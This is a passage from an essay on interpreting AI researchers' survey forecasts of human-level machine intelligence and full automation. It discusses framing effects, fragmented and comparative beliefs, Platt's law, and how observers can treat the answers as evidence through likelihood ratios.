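Conflicting answers could also come from credences a person already had but used on different occasions. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were in fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations.

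Andy Egan, in *Seeing and Believing* (2008), argues that people have several separate systems of belief, and that this can be useful to creatures who sometimes form beliefs badly, because a mistake in one system needn't spread to the others. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo turn the idea into a decision theory in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022). They represent one state of mind with a family of credence functions, each of which applies in a particular kind of situation. A fragmented AI researcher might look like this:

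| Situation | HLMI within 20 years | FAOL within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about progress in AI | 30% | 35% |
| Thinking about particular jobs | 1% | 2% |

Each row is coherent, but the survey takes the HLMI answer from the first row and the FAOL answer from the second, which gives the 30% and 2%.

The table resembles the committee that represents an imprecise credence, except that only one row is active at a time, whereas every committee member counts in every decision. If the researcher thinks about surgeons first, their answer for HLMI should be about 1%, with no sign of hesitation between 1% and 30%.

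Fragmentation also differs from making up an opinion on the spot, because both opinions existed before the survey and should also affect what the person does outside it. A researcher with fragmented beliefs might plan a project on the assumption that AI will soon do most of the work, and the same evening encourage a niece to train as a surgeon. Someone who had never considered the matter wouldn't show this pattern. On Elga and Rayo's theory, rational people needn't see every logical consequence of what they believe, but they should often follow trains of thought that bring their fragments together. Reading the definitions of HLMI and FAOL side by side would be a good occasion to do so.

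### Whether a number formed on the spot is a credence

Most people have never considered whether Canada has more than nine trees, but they would say yes if asked. Robert Audi, in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), distinguishes beliefs people hold even when they aren't thinking about them from a mere readiness to form a belief when the topic comes up. A pollster asking about Canadian trees could ignore the distinction, because any sensible question would get the same answer. But our researcher is ready to say 30% if asked about tasks and 2% if asked about occupations, and there is no obvious reason to think they believed either number all along.

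An answer constructed during a survey can become a credence afterward. Suppose a researcher types 30% for HLMI, keeps that figure in mind when advising students, and gives similar answers when colleagues ask in other ways. The researcher now has a credence of about 0.3, because they use the number as they would use any credence. It would still be a mistake to cite the survey answer as evidence of what they believed beforehand.

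If the researcher has forgotten the number by dinner and would advise a student as though the chance were 2%, the 30% didn't guide their reasoning or decisions as a credence would. A defender of the betting account could reply that the researcher would have bet at 30% while filling in the form, and so had a credence of 30% for a minute. That may be right, but a credence that lasts a minute is of little use in predicting what someone will conclude or do. AI Impacts didn't track respondents' later decisions, so we can't tell from its survey how many kept the numbers they gave.

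Adamczewski writes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". A researcher's opinion is unstable if, for example, their credence in HLMI falls from 0.3 to 0.02 when they think about surgeons, and undefined if they had no credence before being asked. Adamczewski adds that sensitivity to framing partly explains why the answers are so spread out, so the spread doesn't come only from disagreement between experts.

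### Telling made-up opinions from noise and ranges

The readings make different predictions about what would happen if respondents had more time, saw both questions, or learned that their answers conflicted:

| Test | Definite credence, noisily reported | Settled range | Opinion formed on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again after an hour's reflection | Answers approach the same value, whichever question came first | Answers may move, but stay in the range | Answers may still depend on which question came first |
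| Show HLMI and FAOL side by side | The answers move towards the earlier credences | The respondent picks a coherent pair from the ranges | The answers become coherent, but at a level that depends on what came to mind first |
| Point out a conflict | The respondent can often say which answer was wrong | The respondent finds each answer acceptable by itself | The respondent has little basis for choosing which to change |

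Even if respondents revised their answers to be coherent, that wouldn't show that they had held a credence all along. In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered more. But students also tended to offer more for a better wine than for an ordinary one, so their prices made sense relative to each other. AI researchers who saw both definitions might likewise give a sensible pair of probabilities, but whether they gave 30% and 35% or 1% and 2% could depend on where they started.

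A survey could check this by asking a random half of respondents the occupation questions first, then showing everyone both definitions and inviting them to revise their answers. If the two halves still disagreed, that would count against the view that they were reporting definite credences. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because people who form an opinion from scratch might also end up agreeing if reflection brought the same considerations to mind.

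More thought doesn't always have that effect. Zaller and Feldman expected people to give more stable answers if they had to discuss a question before answering it, but found no such improvement, and less politically informed people gave less stable answers. The comparison was unfair, because interviewers offered only the other half of the sample the chance to say they had no interest in the issue. Among the less informed, 38% of people in that half gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those who had to discuss the question first. The option probably removed many of the people with the least stable views from that half. Adding "I have no view on this" as an answer might also be an easy way to improve surveys of AI researchers.

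Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2019), in *Poorly Thought-Out Values*, discuss the difficulty of measuring values that people haven't worked out. An interviewer who spends an hour taking a researcher through surgeons, chatbots and the definition of a task may help them form a credence, but their answer would then be poor evidence of what they thought before the interview.

An easier test could use the existing data. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could compare the effect of the two HLMI wordings on people who had thought a great deal about timing with the effect on people who had thought very little. If 7.6% of those who answered about HLMI were in the first group, there would be about 65 of them for each wording, enough to detect a large difference. A much smaller wording effect in that group would suggest that the others were making up their answers. If the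 effect were just as large, either these researchers still had no settled credence after all their thinking, or the wording was distorting their reports of one.

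## Answers as orderings or attitudes

A researcher who couldn't explain why they answered 30% rather than 40% might still be sure that machines will write good school essays before they prove publishable theorems. Their survey answers may mean only that one event is more likely than another, or will come sooner. The answers might also express how the researcher feels about AI, as "we'll win easily" expresses loyalty to a team. Neither reading requires the exact numbers to mean anything.

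### Comparative probability

On the ordinal reading, the answers express comparative beliefs, which have the form "X is at least as likely as Y". Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, gives several reasons why some philosophers treat comparative beliefs as more basic than credences. One is that they are more realistic, since people don't always have an opinion about which of two claims is likelier. Konek, for example, has none about whether copper is likelier to pass a certain price than nickel is to pass another. An ordering can leave those two claims unranked, whereas precise credences would make them equally likely or one likelier than the other.

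De Finetti proposed conditions for a sensible ordering. Every claim must be at least as likely as a contradiction, and a tautology must be strictly likelier than one. The ordering must be transitive and must rank every pair of claims, which leaves no room for having no opinion about copper and nickel. The remaining condition, *quasi-additivity*, does the work of the rule that probabilities add up:

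If Z can't be true together with X or with Y, then X is at least as likely as Y exactly when "X or Z" is at least as likely as "Y or Z".

For example, someone who thinks HLMI is more likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the 2040s must also think it more likely to arrive in "the 2030s or the 2050s" than in "the 2040s or the 2050s", because adding the same alternative to both sides doesn't change which is more likely.

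An ordering carries much less information than a set of credences. Someone who ranks the 2030s above the 2040s, and the 2040s above the 2050s, might have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, or of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.01. A city deciding whether to build a retraining centre would need to know which set of credences the person has.

### An ordering that no probabilities fit

De Finetti conjectured that any ordering of finitely many claims that met his conditions would match some probability function. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved this by constructing an ordering that meets all his conditions but matches no probability function. *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement* (Snow, 2005) lists the four comparisons in their ordering that no probability function can match together.

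Suppose that A, B, C, D and E are five periods that together cover every possible date for HLMI, including "never". A researcher makes these judgements:

1. D is likelier than "A or C".
2. "B or C" is likelier than "A or D".
3. "A or E" is likelier than "C or D".
4. "A, C or D" is likelier than "B or E".

None of these looks unreasonable beside the others. But if probabilities *a* to *e* matched the first three judgements, then adding those up would give

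*d* + (*b* + *c*) + (*a* + *e*) > (*a* + *c*) + (*a* + *d*) + (*c* + *d*).

Subtracting *a* + *c* + *d* from both sides leaves *b* + *e* > *a* + *c* + *d*, which contradicts the fourth judgement. De Finetti's conditions don't rule out this ordering because the contradiction appears only when all four comparisons are added. An ordering like this requires at least five possibilities.

Dana Scott published a simpler version of the missing condition in 1964. It concerns two lists of claims that are paired off one to one and are certain to contain the same number of true claims. It makes no sense to think that every claim on the first list is at least as likely as its partner and that at least one is likelier.

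Snow illustrates the condition with bets. For each of the four comparisons, the researcher may take a $1 ticket on either side, and naturally takes the side that seems likelier. The results are:

| HLMI arrives in | Tickets taken that pay | Tickets refused that pay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 |

The researcher thinks the first set of tickets is better, but both sets pay the same in every case. This is milder than a Dutch book, since the researcher doesn't lose anything. So a person can avoid every obvious mistake in comparing dates for HLMI and still have an ordering that no coherent credences could produce.

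### Which orderings survive

The conflict between HLMI and FAOL is much simpler, and de Finetti's conditions are enough to show it. "FAOL without HLMI" must be at least as likely as a contradiction. By quasi-additivity, adding HLMI to both sides preserves the order, so "HLMI, or FAOL without HLMI" is at least as likely as HLMI. If HLMI entails FAOL, then "HLMI, or FAOL without HLMI" is equivalent to FAOL. Any ordering that meets the conditions must therefore put FAOL at least as high as HLMI, but the survey answers put it far lower.

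Giving up quasi-additivity wouldn't help. Snow describes a rival system, possibility, that ranks a combination of outcomes by its most plausible member, so "the 2030s or the 2050s" is only as plausible as the more plausible decade. FAOL would still rank at least as high as HLMI, because every way of reaching HLMI is also a way of reaching FAOL.

Respondents may have meant their numbers to be compared only with their other answers in the same block of questions. A film critic who gives four stars to a comedy and three to a documentary may not mean that the comedy is the better film. If the numbers work like that, the 30% for HLMI and the 2% for FAOL don't conflict, but they also can't be used to say which will come first.

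The orderings are more coherent within a block. FAOL can't come before the automation of shop work, and respondents thought the automation of shop work much more likely than FAOL within twenty years. In the block on specific tasks, machines can't solve a famous open problem in mathematics before they prove a theorem that a top journal would publish, because the solution would itself be such a theorem. Grace and colleagues report forecasts of 27 years for the open problem and 22 for publishable theorems. These figures are in the right order even though they come largely from different people, since each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks.

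Comparisons between blocks are less reliable. HLMI includes every task, so it can't come before machines can prove publishable theorems. Yet the 2016 forecasts put those theorems in 2066, five years after HLMI. A five-year difference that far ahead could easily be chance, and the 2022 forecasts put the theorems first, in 2037, with HLMI in 2060.

### The order of the milestones

AI researchers seem to share a rough sense of which tasks are harder for machines. Thirty-two milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel, appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If the answers express an ordering, both surveys should rank these milestones similarly, even if the dates differ. Ranking them by the median dates that Alexander lists gives a correlation of about 0.6 between the two orders, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents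 in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so memory of old answers doesn't explain the correlation.

That shared sense poorly predicted what happened next. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the 2022 respondents expected machines to master a task and whether machines had mastered it by 2023. The milestone they expected soonest, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, had not yet happened. Only nine of the 32 milestones had happened by then, so a later count could give a different result.

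Respondents may still have expressed a sincere ordering despite the low correlation, because a sincere ordering can be wrong. But the low correlation limits how useful that ordering is to anyone else. Here the order was unreliable as well as the numbers, which weakens the case for the ordinal reading, since its appeal comes partly from seeming to keep only the sound part of the answers.

### Saying what an audience wants to hear

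On the attitudinal reading, a date or a probability conveys optimism, caution or support for the field. Peter McCluskey (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, suggested that researchers might adjust their answers to suit an audience. They might want funders to believe that AI can solve its problems within a researcher's career, and voters to believe that it won't cause mass unemployment until today's workers have retired. The first motive would produce earlier dates for HLMI and the second would produce later dates for FAOL, which is the pattern in the data.

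McCluskey had doubts about this explanation. The gap seemed too large, and the explanation implied that most machine-learning researchers were either liars or so unsure about HLMI that they didn't notice the adjustment. He also wondered why experienced researchers gave later dates than new ones. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on the HLMI forecasts. If people were choosing dates to fall within their own careers, experienced researchers should have named earlier dates, because they have fewer working years left.

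The other answers don't seem meant to reassure voters. Respondents expected machines to be able to do shop work fairly soon, and a great many voters work in shops. Of those asked about the next thirty years, 71% thought that AI worsening economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 86% thought the same about the spread of false information. The organisers had also promised to keep the results anonymous, so nobody could win a grant by giving a particular answer, though a respondent might still care how the profession looked.

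General enthusiasm for AI doesn't fit the answers well either. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. They gave an extremely good outcome a median chance of 15%, against 10% for those educated in North America. But they also gave human extinction or something similar a median chance of 10%, twice that of respondents from North America or Europe. They seem to expect AI to have larger effects, good and bad, which is closer to a belief about AI than to a favourable feeling towards it.

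Trying to influence an audience also doesn't explain why answers differ between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings. Someone who wanted to impress funders or calm voters would have the same reason to do so under both.

### Platt's law

Alexander suggests a subtler kind of signalling, in which people may choose a number of years for the impression it gives, such as "this is hard, but not impossible, and I support the people working on it". The same number would give that impression in any year. Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, is the observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Thirty years is soon enough to interest the listener, but far enough off that nobody will ask which current project will deliver it, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

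If people use the same rule to turn a task's difficulty into a number of years whenever they are asked, that could explain why the 2016 survey looked so much more accurate than the 2022 one. When Alexander scored the 2016 answers, six milestones had come sooner than the median forecast and six later, and only one result fell outside the respondents' 90% range. In 2022, nine came sooner and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the range. Suppose people always say "six years" about a task of middling difficulty, and machines master it in 2023. The forecast made in 2016 would be only one year too early, while the same answer in 2022 would be five years too late.

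The rule can be tested by comparing answers from 2016 and 2022. Someone with a fixed date in mind would have given the same date both times, and someone with a fixed distance in mind would have added six years. The date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

However, few milestones moved by about three years. In Alexander's list, nine stayed within a year of their old date and ten moved by five or six years. Much of this pattern comes from round-number answers. The median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones in 2016, and exactly five years for 16 in 2022. Eight milestones went from ten years to five, so their dates look nearly fixed, moving only from 2026 to 2027, even though the distance halved. The three-year median is therefore weak evidence for any particular mixture of the two rules. It fits people who think in steps of five or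 ten years, whether to give an impression or because they have only a rough opinion.

Forecasts for the hardest tasks are a clearer test of Platt's law, and they do not fit it. The median forecast fell from 50 years away to 15 for proving publishable theorems, from 35 to 5 for matching the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition, and from 30 to 10 for writing a best-seller. Then, in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates for the 32 milestones moved an average of one year earlier. If the distance had stayed fixed, they would have moved about a year later.

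The headline forecasts don't keep a fixed distance either:

| Edition | HLMI forecast | HLMI at a fixed 45 years | FAOL forecast | FAOL at a fixed 122 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2061 | 2138 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2067 | 2164 | 2144 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2068 | 2116 | 2145 |

The forecast date for HLMI stayed about the same from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The forecast date for FAOL first moved later by much more than the six years that had passed, then moved 48 years earlier.

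A defender of the attitudinal reading could reply that attitudes change too, and that ChatGPT made it more respectable to say "soon" about AI. That may be true, but it makes the reading much harder to test, because an attitude that changes when AI improves behaves as a credence would.

A more recent forecast seems to fit Platt's law. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds come between 24 and 39 years after the survey, a range that includes 30 years. But one survey can't show whether the distance is fixed, and this definition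 of AGI covers only non-physical work, so the result isn't comparable with the HLMI forecasts.

The same panel had answered another question, on how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, twice, nine months apart. People who always expect great changes to be equally far off should have forecast a slightly smaller impact the second time, because 2040 was nearer. Among those who answered both times, the average forecast instead rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record).

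A forecast of about thirty years can also come from a calculation, rather than from choosing a number that sounds right. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and when someone could afford it. The middle estimate was 2052, then 32 years away. Two years later, Cotra revised it to 2040.

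### When "50%" means "no idea"

Platt's law fails as a general account, but people do sometimes use numbers to express something other than a probability. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined why far more people answered 50% than nearby numbers in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. The excess of 50s disappeared when the researchers replaced the blank space with a scale showing the possible answers. They concluded that some people had written 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as in "I have no idea". Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, treat such answers as a problem for anyone who relies on the numbers, and consider how to redistribute the excess.

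AI Impacts also used blank boxes, and its median answer for HLMI within 40 years was exactly 50%. Some of those answers may have meant "I don't know". The published answers would show whether 50% was unusually common compared with 40% and 60%, though a cluster might also come from rounding. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) used a more direct method, asking 1,020 people for their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, and then whether that number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. The same follow-up question would suit an AI survey.

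People's use of "fifty-fifty" to mean "no idea" can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, though. They presumably have no better idea about FAOL than about HLMI, so they should have answered 50% for FAOL at least as often. But the median probability they gave for FAOL within 50 years was 10%.

### Attitude and credence in one answer

Political surveys provide the best evidence that attitudes can affect factual answers. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts such as the state of the economy, in ways that flatter their own party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered some people small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the apparent gap in beliefs may be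 "more illusory than real", and that people often recognise how little they know.

Later research suggests a smaller effect. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises a review by the political scientist Matthew Graham of two decades of such studies. In that review, about a quarter of the measured bias came from people giving more partisan answers than they believed. The two common explanations are that people knowingly misreport their beliefs to cheer for their side, and that their loyalties affect which facts come to mind, so they sincerely reach a convenient answer. Payment could reduce either effect, because people would lose money by cheering or would have a reason to think harder.

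A partisan's answer can be partly cheering and still reflect what the person believes. A football supporter might say that the team has an 80% chance of winning but bet as if it were 60%. If the star striker is injured, the supporter might say 60% and bet as if it were 40%. The supporter adds twenty points out of loyalty each time, but the answer still falls when the credence falls. An AI researcher's 30% for HLMI could likewise be a credence of 20% raised by enthusiasm, or a credence of 40% lowered by professional caution.

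An attitude that shifted both answers equally wouldn't put HLMI ahead of FAOL. It would have to raise the HLMI answer or lower the FAOL answer, as in McCluskey's suggestion about funders and voters. This could happen without the researcher lying, since pride in the field or sympathy for people who might lose their jobs could affect which considerations come to mind. If so, the attitudinal reading is hard to tell apart from the view that people form their opinions on the spot.

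Paying for accuracy could help separate the two, but waiting until 2047 to pay out on HLMI is impractical. Graham and Yair (2023) point out another problem, which is that respondents paid for correct answers on disputed topics may give the answer they think the researcher believes. Their solution was to have people bet on future events, so that the outcome decides who gets paid. A survey of AI researchers could offer a random half of respondents bets on milestones due within a year or two. If the bets changed the forecasts by much, the unpaid answers probably contained some cheering or careless thinking. A small change would suggest that researchers meant what they said about the near future, though they might still be more willing to cheer about a date thirty years away.

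## What the answers can tell someone else

Someone planning a career or a pension scheme wants to know when machines will be able to do people's jobs, and has little reason to care about AI researchers' states of mind. A survey helps them only if the answers are some guide to when that will happen. Whether the answers are useful to other people therefore depends partly on how AI develops, and not only on what the respondents had in mind.

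### The argument for ignoring the answers

The case that the survey is uninformative runs roughly like this:

1. Changes of wording that have nothing to do with AI move the answers by decades.
2. If something irrelevant moves the answers that far, they don't track when HLMI or FAOL will arrive.
3. Answers that don't track an event shouldn't change anyone's credence in it.
4. So the survey shouldn't change anyone's credence about HLMI or FAOL.

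Katja Grace reportedly came close to this view after the 2016 edition. She concluded that AI researchers' opinions were not a decent guide to the future and that estimates of AI timelines should give them much less weight, which still leaves them some. In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues count framing effects as evidence that even the averaged answers to a question are not an accurate guide, but they also call researchers' predictions "one important piece of the puzzle".

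Grace argues in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that the forecasts are worth considering because a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future. The guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and responding with closer study rather than acting on the exact numbers.

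### What a government needs before it acts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a different case against relying on such numbers, though they discuss the probability that AI causes human extinction rather than the date of HLMI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. A forecaster can calculate from a trusted theory, as with asteroid impacts, but no such theory covers technology and governance. Otherwise, the forecaster can only offer a personal judgement and ask the sceptic to trust it.

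Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't justify trusting the judgement, because skill at predicting one kind of event may not carry over to another. If someone who is good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start preparing for aliens. Track records also reveal almost nothing about whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a number below 1%. If their forecasts were scored by squared error, the better forecaster would need to make about a trillion of them to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

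The problem with small risks hardly affects HLMI, since the median answers for the next ten to forty years range from 10% to 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat AI milestones differently from extinction. They accept that skill in predicting past milestones is evidence of skill in predicting future ones, as long as the milestone is well defined. Their example of a badly defined milestone is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but only because the question defined parity by exam results, which they thought were weak evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

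Even so, they want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply collect researchers' numbers and publish an average. They see no reason why averaging should help if most respondents share the same biases. That objection applies to forecasts of HLMI as much as to forecasts of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue from legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason they could reasonably accept, and a researcher's hunch isn't one. They don't mind companies using forecasts, and they ask for less justification for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption. So a survey might rightly change a minister's credence and still be far too weak to justify a ban. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, adds that expert judgement may be the best evidence available on catastrophic risks, but that policymakers don't have to ask for it as probabilities.

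### Treating answers as data

The question's wording and HLMI's arrival date could both affect the answers, so the effect of wording alone is not a reason to ignore the survey. A better test is whether the answers would probably have been different if HLMI were further away.

An observer can apply that test without adopting anybody's number. The decision analyst Peter Morris proposed in 1974 that decision makers treat an expert's probability as a piece of data, and the external approach of Lindley and colleagues does the same. The strength of the data is the *likelihood ratio*:

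likelihood ratio = P(answers | HLMI within 20 years) / P(answers | no HLMI within 20 years).

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, and the observer updates them by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a minister has a credence of 0.30 in HLMI within twenty years. The minister thinks that answers like those in the survey had a 60% chance of appearing if HLMI will arrive in that time, and a 40% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. Multiplying the old odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, by this ratio gives new odds of about 0.64, so the minister's credence rises to 0.64 / 1.64, or about 0.39. If the minister had thought the answers equally likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and the credence would have stayed at 0.30.

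This calculation doesn't require the answers to be coherent or to report a credence. A barometer's reading helps predict storms even though it isn't a credence, and a barometer that always reads too low still falls before a storm. Similarly, a researcher who made up an answer about HLMI on the spot, from memories of what chatbots can do, may still be giving others information about chatbots.

A large wording effect is compatible with this. Call an even-odds date "early" if it is within 25 years, and suppose the chances of getting an early median date are:

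| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI arrives within 20 years | 90% | 30% |
| It doesn't | 60% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of an early date | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In this invented example, the wording triples the chance of an early date, but an early date is equally good evidence under both wordings. A late date is stronger evidence under fixed probabilities, where its likelihood ratio is 10/40, or 0.25, and it would cut the minister's credence from 0.30 to about 0.10. Under fixed years the ratio is 70/80, or 0.875, and the credence would fall only to 0.27. An observer who knows how the wording affects people can allow for it when interpreting their answers.

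Two conflicting answers can together be evidence for HLMI. The real survey produced an early date under fixed probabilities (20 years) and a late one under fixed years (40 years). If the two groups' errors were independent, the invented figures would give a combined ratio of 1.5 × 0.875, or about 1.3, and the minister's credence would rise to 0.36.

The real likelihood ratios are unknown, because nobody can rerun the survey in worlds where HLMI is near and worlds where it is far away. The ratio would be 1 if researchers' answers depended only on what the question brought to mind, and this had nothing to do with HLMI's actual distance. The framing effects are a reason to assume a ratio fairly close to 1, though not exactly 1, since they show that much of what determines the answers is irrelevant to how close HLMI is.

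It is also easy to make the ratio much too large by treating the answers as independent. If each researcher's answer had a ratio of only 1.05, a hundred independent answers would have a combined ratio of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, which would raise the minister's probability from 0.30 to 0.98. That is absurd, because AI researchers read the same papers, use the same systems and probably make many of the same mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to worry about shared biases here. A thousand extra respondents make the average answer more precise but add little evidence about HLMI.

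Observers also have to avoid counting the same news twice. Someone who has followed AI closely may already know most of what the researchers were reacting to, and would then learn less from their answers than a minister who has never used a chatbot.

### What each use requires

Taking the headline year at face value requires the most assumptions. For 2047 to be the year by which researchers think HLMI is as likely as not, the errors from the two wordings have to cancel, and the fitting and averaging mustn't add any more. Some of the fitted curves are poor. Adamczewski shows one that gives a 99.98% chance within 150 years for a respondent who said 90%. Better fitting barely changes the averages, but the choice of average can change the result a great deal. The mean curve for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843, although the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities wording put a 90% chance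 only a hundred years away. Adamczewski advises against reporting a single median year and would rather give two points on the curve, which conveys the uncertainty better but still relies on the errors cancelling.

A single probability, such as the 30% for HLMI within twenty years, doesn't depend on the fitted curves. But anyone who adopts it as their own credence needs evidence that the respondents are *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of the things they call 30% likely happen, or that they are miscalibrated in a known way that can be corrected for. Without such evidence, some decisions are still the same under either wording. If a training scheme is worth paying for whenever HLMI has at least a 10% chance within twenty years, the 30% from one wording and the 50% from the other both support it. If the threshold is 40%, the choice depends on the wording. The 2% for FAOL is below both thresholds,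 so using it would rule the scheme out.

The gap between wordings requires very little, because random assignment is enough to show that the wording caused it. It mostly tells an observer about the respondents, but it also puts a minimum on their error. Let *t* be whatever even-odds date the evidence best supports. Then for any two answers *a* and *b*,

|*a* − *t*| + |*b* − *t*| ≥ |*a* − *b*|.

The median answers for HLMI were 20 and 40 years, so at least one of them is off by at least ten years. The gap doesn't limit how large the errors could be. If the best-supported date were five years away, the answers would be 15 and 35 years too late.

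A trend is more robust than a date as long as the questions stay the same. If a wording always adds the same error *b* to people's view *v*, the error disappears when we subtract one year's answers from another's:

(*v*₂₀₂₃ + *b*) − (*v*₂₀₂₂ + *b*) = *v*₂₀₂₃ − *v*₂₀₂₂.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for both HLMI and FAOL changed by more than chance would explain. In 2023, even the wording that produced later forecasts put HLMI 34 years away, closer than the 37 years from both wordings combined in 2022. The 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, which suggests that the wider pool of respondents that year did not produce a false trend.

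The error may multiply people's answers instead of adding to them, since the fixed-years wording roughly doubles the distance to HLMI. In that case we should compare proportional changes. In one year, the combined forecast for HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, and the one for FAOL went from 142 to 93. Both distances fell by about 35%, even though the predicted date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL.

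This is the best evidence in the survey that the answers respond to AI as well as to wording, but it isn't conclusive. Press coverage of ChatGPT could have shortened people's forecasts whether or not HLMI was any nearer. The forecasts also moved in opposite directions over the previous six years, with HLMI getting nearly a fifth closer and FAOL about a sixth further away.

Trends can also show that forecasters are slow to react. A coherent person who expected to raise a credence later would raise it now. If successive editions of a survey keep bringing the dates forward, an observer may suspect that the respondents are lagging behind events. AI Impacts has now published the 2024 edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

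Disagreement among respondents is informative too, and it requires only that they answered the same question. Adamczewski's pooled curves give the middle half of respondents anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. As Grace and colleagues point out, when answers differ this much, not many of them can be close to the truth. The average may still do better. For squared error there is an exact relationship:

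average error of individuals = error of their average + variance of their answers.

The middle 70% of answers run from a 4% to a 75% chance of HLMI within twenty years. Two researchers at those extremes have an average forecast of 39.5%, with a variance of 0.126. If HLMI arrives by then, their individual squared errors average 0.492, while the squared error of their average forecast is 0.366. If it doesn't, these errors are 0.282 and 0.156. In both cases, the average forecast's error is lower by 0.126, the variance. Wide disagreement is therefore a reason not to trust any one researcher, and to prefer the average to a researcher picked at random. The average can still be badly wrong if everyone errs in the same direction.

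Some people use the survey to learn about researchers rather than about AI. Grace notes that commentators often used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about it causing human extinction. Answers must be sincere to refute that claim, but they don't have to be accurate. The wording of the question also matters much less here. Across four different questions in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so that figure doesn't come from a few enthusiasts.

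### The record in late 2026

The forecasts that have come due mostly underestimated AI progress. In Todd's October 2026 comparison, which covered eighteen months, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

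AI Impacts' own respondents made the biggest miss, which was in mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher in the 2024 edition didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. An even-odds date of 2054 leaves some chance of an earlier solution, so a correct solution wouldn't refute the respondents outright. It would still count heavily in favour of anyone who thought an early solution likely. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, and a correct solution would favour a forecast of 50% over Todd's by a likelihood ratio of about seven.

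Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. The forecasts that were too slow were mainly about what AI can do and what people will pay for it. HLMI and FAOL are also about what machines can do, so the misses on capabilities are more relevant to them than the accurate forecasts about employment.

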